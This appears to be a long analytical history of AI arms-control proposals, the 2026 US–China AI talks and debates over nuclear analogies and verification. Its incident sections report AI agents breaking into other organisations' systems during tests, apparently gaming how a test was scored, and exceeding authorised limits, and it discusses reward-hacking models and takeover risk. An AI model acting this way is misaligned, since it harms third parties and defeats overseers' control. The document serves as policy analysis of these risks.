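Scher and colleagues explain the precedents, mostly nuclear, for each article of their draft. They modeled the preamble and the opening promise on those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the numerical limit on training, they cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The chip register follows START I, under which the two sides exchanged the locations of their missiles. START I also kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make checking easier, and the draft asks countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers for the same reason. The promise not to interfere with other countries' satellites comes from the ABM Treaty, and the cameras follow the practice of the IAEA, which has more than 1,400.

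The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as the precedent for this clause, but almost the same words appear in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The draft's challenge inspections do come from the chemical convention. Its limits on research draw on the American atomic energy law of 1946, which made whole areas of nuclear knowledge secret by default.

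The other designs borrowed different parts of nuclear history. OpenAI's leaders took the idea of an inspectorate, Hendrycks and colleagues took mutual deterrence, and Péczeli's notices and dialogues resemble the precautions that followed the Cuban missile crisis.

Scher and colleagues say that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. Some of their precedents do not show even that. They cite the INF Treaty's inspectors as a model for monitoring chip factories and data centres, but those inspectors stayed outside the missile factory and examined vehicles as they left. The AI inspectors would work inside a rival's data centres and read the code for its training runs. No nuclear treaty requires a departing member to give up its equipment, or its other members to accept attacks in advance.

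Under the limit on training, inspectors do not have to judge a developer's intentions, because any run above 10²⁴ operations breaks the agreement, whatever its stated purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal report's rule on uranium mines had the same advantage.

The MIRI draft lets the present owners keep their chips instead of handing them to an international body. A government that broke the agreement could therefore start training almost at once. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others much more time to react. Scher and colleagues considered this but judged the loss too great, because people would also lose the AI they already use.

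## AI incidents, appeals for a slowdown and the US–China talks of 2026

No government had adopted any of these treaty designs by the summer of 2026. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers without authorisation. The companies paused part of their work, and several of their leaders asked for a slower pace. The American and Chinese governments agreed to alert each other to accidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

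### The incidents and the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the attack had more to do with learning how the test was scored than with stealing the answers.

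At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that these tests went back to April.

These incidents fell well short of the disaster the MIRI researchers fear, because people could still stop the agents once they knew about them. But OpenAI did not know what its system had done until a week after the attack ended.

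No major laboratory stopped work when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, but in 2026 two of them paused some of theirs. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached an outside system without permission, and the company announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

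So the companies did more in response to the incidents than they had in response to the warnings. But the pauses were narrow, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers also has legal and commercial reasons to be careful, regardless of its views on the risk of human extinction.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

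In July, employees of AI companies appealed for a slower pace in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* reports that AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face had worried him. AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he predicted a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down.

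Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, with the same standing access as employees. The companies would then coordinate how fast they advanced, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace should be slower and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His answer is fair for a company that has found a fault in its own model, but it does not help one that wants to slow down and expects to lose its customers to a less careful rival. Amodei's second step is meant to address that problem.

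As OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* explains, Amodei's essay argued that the United States could slow down only by as much as it was ahead of China. If American companies led by, say, eight months, they could spend eight extra months on safety, but only once. To get more time, they would need either a Chinese slowdown or a longer lead. Amodei therefore called for bans on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and for action against smuggling and "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Altman and Musk endorsed the slower pace but did not say publicly whether they supported these measures.

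Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but the measures in his plan that would protect the American lead give China a reason not to cooperate. The nuclear record is not encouraging, since the Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles only after it had caught up with the United States. Amodei could reply that he cannot wait for China to catch up, because by then the United States would have no lead left to use.

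### Washington's reply

President Trump answered the next day, during a visit to Ireland. He said that negative forces were playing up things that would never happen, and that the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins". (He repeated the line in November with "SI" for "super intelligence", which is now his administration's word for AI of any kind.)

His view was very far from the companies'. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the two-state illustration at the start, a much smaller disagreement was enough to make both states build. A president who thinks the disaster will not happen has no reason to give up a lead to prevent it.

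On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It concerns how companies manage risks and does not address how fast they advance. On the day he signed it, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord resembles the voluntary first stage that OpenAI's leaders had suggested in 2023.

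### China and "fearmongering"

On 14 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Amodei's essay. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Xinhua presented this as his response to the American calls for slower development, which makes it sound as though China was dismissing the danger.

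Guo's phrase is different in the Chinese text, which *Legal Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, gives as 散播各种威胁叙事, or "spreading various threat narratives". The newspaper also says he was answering a question about American companies' claims that Chinese AI threatened the United States, so he seems to have been objecting mainly to fear of China. When asked the next day how China judged the risks of AI itself, he called for safeguards to stop it "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

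Other Chinese officials expressed the same fear. EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, asked for a "security barrier" around AI and closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and military uses. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused him of protecting a monopoly.

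Amodei's appeal combined fear of the technology with fear of China. The Chinese government accepted something like the first fear but took offence at the second. Leaving out the call for export controls might have made the appeal more acceptable to Beijing, but would probably have weakened its support in Washington.

### The September agreement

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI". The dialogue covers AI in general, not just machines far beyond human ability, although its American name is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments also agreed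 to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The summer's incidents can explain at most part of this. Trump and Xi had already agreed on an AI dialogue in Beijing in May, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported at the time, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents are more likely to have influenced the incident channel, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, about ten weeks after the attack. An accident is an obvious reason to want such a channel, although neither government gave the attack as its reason.

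Commentators in both countries saw the other side's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argued that Beijing wanted limits on AI because it was behind and hoped to slow everyone else down. If people on each side interpret offers to talk this way, governments will find it hard to make larger offers.

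The September agreement was also closer to American wishes than Chinese ones. China has long argued for broad rules under the United Nations. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to Guo that the agreement reflected the narrower American approach, which concentrates on safety and early warning. According to the China Review News Agency, Guo replied that the UN should still be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States.

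### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would come closest to affecting what companies build. But a government that explains how it tests for a dangerous ability may also reveal which abilities its country's models have, a problem that inspections also posed during the Cold War.

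Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

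China's version is vaguer. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was Xi's proposal about AI in general, not a commitment by both leaders. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

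Bessent's two phrases also mean different things. A drone would not be allowed to pick out and attack a lorry by itself if humans had to take part in every military decision, but it could do so once a general had ordered the offensive if they had to take part only in major actions. The second reading fits American policy much better. In September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two days after the Shenzhen meeting the United States was among the main opponents in Geneva of binding rules on autonomous weapons.

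People can also be involved in decisions they have hardly thought about. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If a system proposed 300 targets an hour to one officer, he would have twelve seconds to consider each.

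Even so, the pledge goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. If the two armies took the new pledge seriously, it would rule out a system that could start a war before anyone knew it had begun.

Trump made clear in Shenzhen that he did not want the agreement to expand. He told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", if they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports both statements. He may have meant that he would accept a few rules agreed with China but none from an international body. That would exclude the UN process that China prefers and most designs for an AI treaty.

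### Accidents yes, development no

| Feared event | What the two governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| An AI accident that looks like an attack | A channel for communicating about incidents | Which incidents count and what to disclose |
| A military crisis that grows through misunderstanding | Faster work on crisis communications | The arrangements themselves |
| AI that starts a major military operation | Human involvement, by Bessent's account | What "major" and "involved" mean, and any way to check |
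| Loss of control over a more advanced system | Talks about risks, perhaps with an exchange of testing methods | Any limit on what companies build |
| A rival that gets ahead | Nothing | The whole competition |

Both governments agreed to the measures that required them to give up the least. Neither gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack, so they can address that fear together without giving up anything they value. A limit on development would require both to give up a good deal, and each would have to believe that the other was complying.

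Dodge and Hochberg think such limits would be a mistake. They expect that China would sign them and cheat, while American companies would have to obey because courts would make them. The secret Soviet germ programme shows that this is a reasonable thing to worry about. They also argue that nobody could verify a limit, because one model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a fraudulent email at noon, and because computing time and models are not things that inspectors can cap. (Their article notes that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section that contains this argument.)

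The point about verification is weaker than it looks. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, which they consider possible because American and allied companies control the supply. That control would also help inspectors count chips, as the MIRI draft proposes. The leaks that Dodge and Hochberg cite, such as Chinese buyers renting restricted chips through cloud services, are a problem for both a chip register and export controls.

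The two governments are dealing with their fear of each other separately. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in other countries. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes two rival groups of countries formed around AI. The American-led group, with 26 signatories, aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals, while a Chinese-led organisation with 37 members promises "AI for All". China's offer to help poorer countries with AI resembles Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Dodge and Hochberg make the same comparison as a warning, because some countries that received nuclear help went on to build weapons.

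On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed deterrence by sabotage in 2025, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

### The channel and the hotline

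Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison with the 1963 hotline is natural, because both arrangements followed a scare and neither limits weapons.

The hotline was meant to speed up messages between leaders who already knew what they wanted to say. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their officials can telephone each other. Finding out what has happened is the harder problem with AI. The Soviet and American governments owned their missiles and generally knew where they were, whereas AI agents belong to private companies. In July, OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked another company. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent that week facing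 an attack from American servers that Washington could not explain.

They would also have to believe the explanation when it came. In the Middle East war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft near the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship. Soviet ships in the area could check this by watching where the aircraft went. A message that a break-in was the work of a company's stray AI agents is much harder to check, and a government that had ordered the break-in would send the same message. A government telling the truth could offer the company's records as proof, but these would show a rival how the system worked.

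A closer model may be the agreement on nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. It required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The AI channel does not yet define the incidents it covers, and Berkowitz found it unclear which would qualify. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because Hugging Face is an American company.

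A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed the hotline within weeks, so a bigger step can follow a small precaution. But the test-ban talks had gone on for almost five years by then, whereas the United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on training AI. Trump and Xi may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

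## Whether the warnings and the nuclear comparison are believed

Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate limits on training AI, partly because many of the people who would have to accept such limits do not believe the case for them. Some doubt the danger. Others distrust the companies that describe it, or think nobody could check an agreement. Much of the argument is about nuclear weapons, because people who warn about AI so often compare the two.

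### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Nuclear policy specialists Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda criticised the comparison in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, published in Russian. They mention that Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to Anthropic's employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the Manhattan Project. They object that inspectors can track uranium and plutonium far more easily than the ingredients of an AI system. Governments built the bomb and tightly control it, while private companies build AI, partly for profit, and move faster than governments can regulate them. AI is also entering almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology has fairly few uses. And AI has had no equivalent of the bombing of Hiroshima, which they think turned fear into political action.

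They also think the comparison makes nuclear arms control look more successful than it was. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes because the United States offered them protection and threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to build it anyway. These cases usefully correct the idea that the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone kept the number of nuclear states down to nine. But the essay overstates what force achieved when it says that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's programme. Israel destroyed a reactor in 1981, and Iraq secretly kept trying to build a bomb until the Gulf War.

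AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima, but that matters less than it seems to, because a disaster can make people demand action without making two rivals agree on what to do. The bombing of Hiroshima frightened people all over the world, and the Baruch Plan still failed within a few years. The nuclear powers agreed to their first important limits on weapons only in 1963, after fallout and the Cuban missile crisis.

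Some people still expect that it will take a disaster to get leaders to act. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, described one to the podcaster Liron Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. In their example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die, after which Trump negotiates directly with Xi. They call a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Arms agreements don't always need ratification, though, since Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by an ordinary vote of both houses. The brothers also raise a more serious worry, that nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. If so, leaders who waited for a disaster would have to make a deal in a hurry without a good way to check it.

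Private ownership is a real difference, but governments can order companies to keep records and admit inspectors, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do with private chemical plants. To do this, a government has to know what its own companies are doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches this conclusion with a model of two states racing towards AGI. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. The two then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot tell what its own industry is doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying, so restraint can fail even when both sides want it. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), the two critics likewise put governing AI at home ahead of any international scheme.

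The comparison is weakest on civilian use. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release. No nuclear technology ever reached the public that way. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed to base policy for such a general-purpose technology on the nuclear analogy. This is a strong argument against limiting who may have AI, but a weaker one against limiting the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

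### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. The blast and fire of a nuclear attack do their damage at once, whereas a nuclear winter would spread through the world's systems in complicated and uncertain ways. They thought AI was already disrupting societies in a similar way, through disinformation, polarisation and fake media. They also worried that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack would bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous.

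Their comparison with nuclear winter suits the harms they list, and people can accept it without waiting for an AI disaster like Hiroshima. But it is an odd choice for persuading sceptics, because scientists have argued for decades about how severe a nuclear winter would be. It also concerns a different fear from the one behind the MIRI researchers' draft treaty. The attack on Hugging Face was not a gradual disruption, since it was over in three days.

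### Limited lessons, and chips as uranium

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon write that verification is one of the areas where the nuclear comparison does offer guidance. They complain that people who write about AI tend to mix up two jobs. The IAEA inspects a country to check whether its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control inspectors help one rival check whether another is keeping to an agreed limit, and their methods vary with the limit. Panda and McKeon add that technology has sometimes held nuclear verification back, but that the main obstacles have been political.

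Even so, they want technical work to start before leaders are ready to use it. Their article shows a picture from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. A treaty capping the size of underground tests had been signed in 1974, but it came into force only two years after the experiment. Better relations under Gorbachev were probably the main reason, but the scientists had measurement methods ready for the politicians to use.

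Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the comparison more broadly after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress how badly the model fits. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, cautionary examples such as the failed Baruch Plan, and an easier way to discuss radical proposals. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. That is reasonable, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to discredit, since a bad fit counts in its favour as much as a good one. Hatz also chose works that use nuclear history to make recommendations, so the review provides little evidence of how many researchers would rather not use it.

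The usual answer to the objection about uranium is that people can track computer chips instead, because chips are physical objects and a handful of companies control their supply. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues that uses this reasoning and also describes its limits. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Once someone has trained a model, other people can run copies of it on other chips. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

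Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because they can be counted individually and have serial numbers. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a large plant processes 8 tonnes a year and can measure the amount only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, even if everyone is honest. A cheat would need hundreds or thousands of chips for a big training run, so the loss of a few would matter very little. A register of chips could therefore be quite a good way to find large training runs, but it would do nothing about existing models, which are what people who fear terrorists worry about most.

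### Daley's loop

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. Daley, who drew on the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections, examined this problem for a fairly mild agreement between the United States and China. Neither country would have to cap its training, but each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation, and companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint body would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would aim to warn each side about what the other was doing, which might suit both if neither expected a small lead to last.

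Daley's main claim is that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. More access for inspectors makes it easier to trust the records, but it also reveals more secrets, as Coe and Vaynman found with missiles. The parties can protect the secrets by showing inspectors less, which leaves more doubt. Better analysis, helped by AI, can detect more from the same records, but it can also reveal what the records were meant to conceal. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which would again expose more secrets.

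An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a country has 200 large data centres and one is hiding a forbidden run. To protect secrets, the inspectors see only electricity use. Their method has a 90% chance of catching the guilty site and gives a false alarm at 5% of the innocent ones. They should expect about eleven alarms, ten of them false. To find out which were false, they would have to go inside all eleven sites and see the secrets of ten honest operators while looking for one cheat. If they stayed outside, the alarms would remain unexplained, and a sceptical senator could complain about them.

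Cryptography might help. Lawfare describes methods that would let China run an agreed program on its private records and show the United States only the result, with proof that it had used the right program and records. The United States would learn whether a run had broken the limit without learning how the model worked. But the proof would cover only declared chips, and the inspectors would have to trust the hardware that produced it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from Oxford, discusses the trade-off between transparency and security and the difficulty of proving that something did not happen, but suggests that verification may still be workable.

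Daley shows that these problems affect each other, but they need not keep getting worse. Satellites eased a similar problem with Soviet missiles during the 1960s by letting the United States count launchers without new access on the ground, which helped make SALT possible. Private computation could do something similar for AI, though it is much less proven than satellite photography.

Daley also says his agreement would not make sense in every situation, because a country that thinks a lead in AI could become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, however good the technology for checking is. Verification would also be weakest when people were most afraid. In RAND's model, the threat of detection loses its force as rivals come to believe that AGI is close, because less time is left to punish a cheat.

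### Who gains from the warnings

Many of the public warnings about AI come from people who sell it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng had similarly said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with models that anyone can download free. A simpler charge is that the warnings are advertising, because saying that a product might take over the world implies that it is very good.

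Some evidence supports this. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 Altman called for an international agency while his company lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act.

The companies' business is also hard to reconcile with their warnings. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons contrasts armed forces, which try to keep nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control" at all times, with AI companies, which make money by spreading their models as widely and quickly as possible. If the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, Gibbons argues, the companies ought to guard them like warheads. Gibbons also notes that an American president who can order a nuclear launch has at least been elected and can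 be impeached, while the executives who decide to release a model answer mainly to investors.

The theory of regulatory capture predicts that AI companies would seek rules to protect themselves from competition, but they have not quite behaved that way. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that should have appealed to companies with that aim. It would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, and would have spared small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after changes, and the governor vetoed it. This makes it less likely that the warnings were a plot to get regulation. But a company that warns of extinction and then opposes a fairly mild safety law does not appear very worried, so the episode does not make the companies easier to believe.

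Anthropic's caution has sometimes hurt its business. Gibbons recounts that it lost a contract with the Defense Department because it would not drop its concerns about the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful. Anthropic could have sought attention without losing a contract, which suggests that attention was not its only aim.

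Many of the warnings also come from people who had nothing to sell. In 1951, long before there was an AI industry, the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The MIRI researchers want to stop the AI companies' main business. All of these people have some interests of their own, since campaign groups need donors and scientists like their ideas to matter, but it is hard to see how they would profit from a boom in AI.

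Paul Christiano is a less clear case because he has ties to an AI company but is asking for something that would cost it money. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He argues that rewarding models for high scores in training teaches them to cheat, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks developers should probably slow down now.

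A sincere warning can still be wrong, so people's motives for giving one are weak evidence of whether it is right. Motives matter mainly because outsiders often have to rely on a company's own account of what its systems can do. The attack on Hugging Face was a partial exception, because the victim disclosed it and outsiders at METR studied it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, dispute the danger itself. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will change society about as much, and about as slowly, as electricity did. Researchers can improve a method in months, but companies need years to reorganise their work around it, and longer where mistakes could kill someone. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. If AI spreads at that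 speed, people will have time to find its faults and correct them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's ability from its power. In their view, a capable system can act only through the things people connect it to, and people can restrict its permissions, watch it and shut it off. They doubt that a system would misunderstand an order and turn the world into paperclips, because a system with such poor judgment would have failed at smaller jobs first and nobody would have trusted it with a big one. They oppose non-proliferation because it would concentrate AI in a few hands and leave everyone exposed if those few failed. They would rather make society better able to cope with attacks and accidents.

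Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is less reassuring about accidents inside a laboratory. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and their escape was a failure of the ordinary safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They could answer that the damage was limited and that the company is now fixing the fault, as people do with normal technologies.

They disagree with the MIRI researchers mainly about whether every failure will leave someone able to fix it. An attack that people stopped cannot settle that question, but it does make loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction.

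### Fear as a reason to race

A government that does believe AI could be as powerful as the warnings suggest may decide to build it first. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A few months later, the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

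The first Manhattan Project also began partly because of a warning. In August 1939 Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed, about "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" that Nazi Germany might be working on. The German project never came close to a bomb, but by the time the Allies knew this, the American project was nearly finished. Gibbons recalls that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret. Szilard was not exaggerating for profit, and his fear was reasonable given what he knew, but his warning helped create the weapons he spent much of his later life trying to control.

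The two-state illustration at the start of this history helps explain how this happens. Raising *p* from 0.4% to 0.8% gave each state a reason to refrain if it trusted the other, because the expected loss from building, *pD* = 8, was more than the advantage of building alone, *a* = 6. But a warning that AI could overpower humanity also makes it sound like a powerful weapon. If the same warning doubles *a* to 12 and the loss from falling behind, *l*, to 24, building is again the better choice whatever the other state does. So to encourage restraint, a warning has to make the danger look worse without making the advantage look proportionately bigger, and most accounts of superintelligence make both look bigger.

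RAND's model gives a similar result. Fear deters some cheating, because a state that expects a catastrophe to harm it too has some reason not to cause one. But fear does not deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first. To deter that state, the other side needs a good chance of catching it.

Some people who would like the option of slowing down make a milder form of this argument. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues advise the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time to manage the risks and partly to bargain from a stronger position. They also recommend diplomacy and research on verification, and they admit that they are not sure slowing down would be worthwhile. Their reasoning is coherent from an American point of view and resembles Amodei's, but a Chinese official is likely to see mainly the advice to extend the lead.

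### Promises as a reason to refuse limits

Hopes for a technology can also work against limits on it. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because people would die whom AI could have saved. People who warn about AI have strengthened his argument by predicting large benefits. Amodei, for example, predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI might bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem, since it promised atomic power while asking governments to give up control of it.

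Whether the promise of cures justifies refusing limits on AI depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of disaster. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would one day prevent half of these deaths, so that a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people. The delay would then save lives on average if it reduced the chance of that disaster by about 0.4 percentage points or more. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily think that a year of safety work would achieve this, but someone who puts it at zero could not. People who already disbelieve the warnings will therefore find the promise of cures a good reason to refuse limits, while everyone else still has to estimate the risk.

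Andreessen also assumes that the benefits require the forbidden systems. The MIRI draft would let people keep using today's models and researching uses such as diagnosing disease. Nobody knows how many of the cures would come from those models and that research, and how many would require much more capable systems.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists have also studied frightening messages about smaller risks. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 articles with about 27,000 participants. The studies compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a message meant to frighten them with those of people who received a less frightening message or none. On average, the more frightening messages moved people towards the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.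 The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something effective, and when the action was needed only once. The researchers found no conditions under which the messages backfired.

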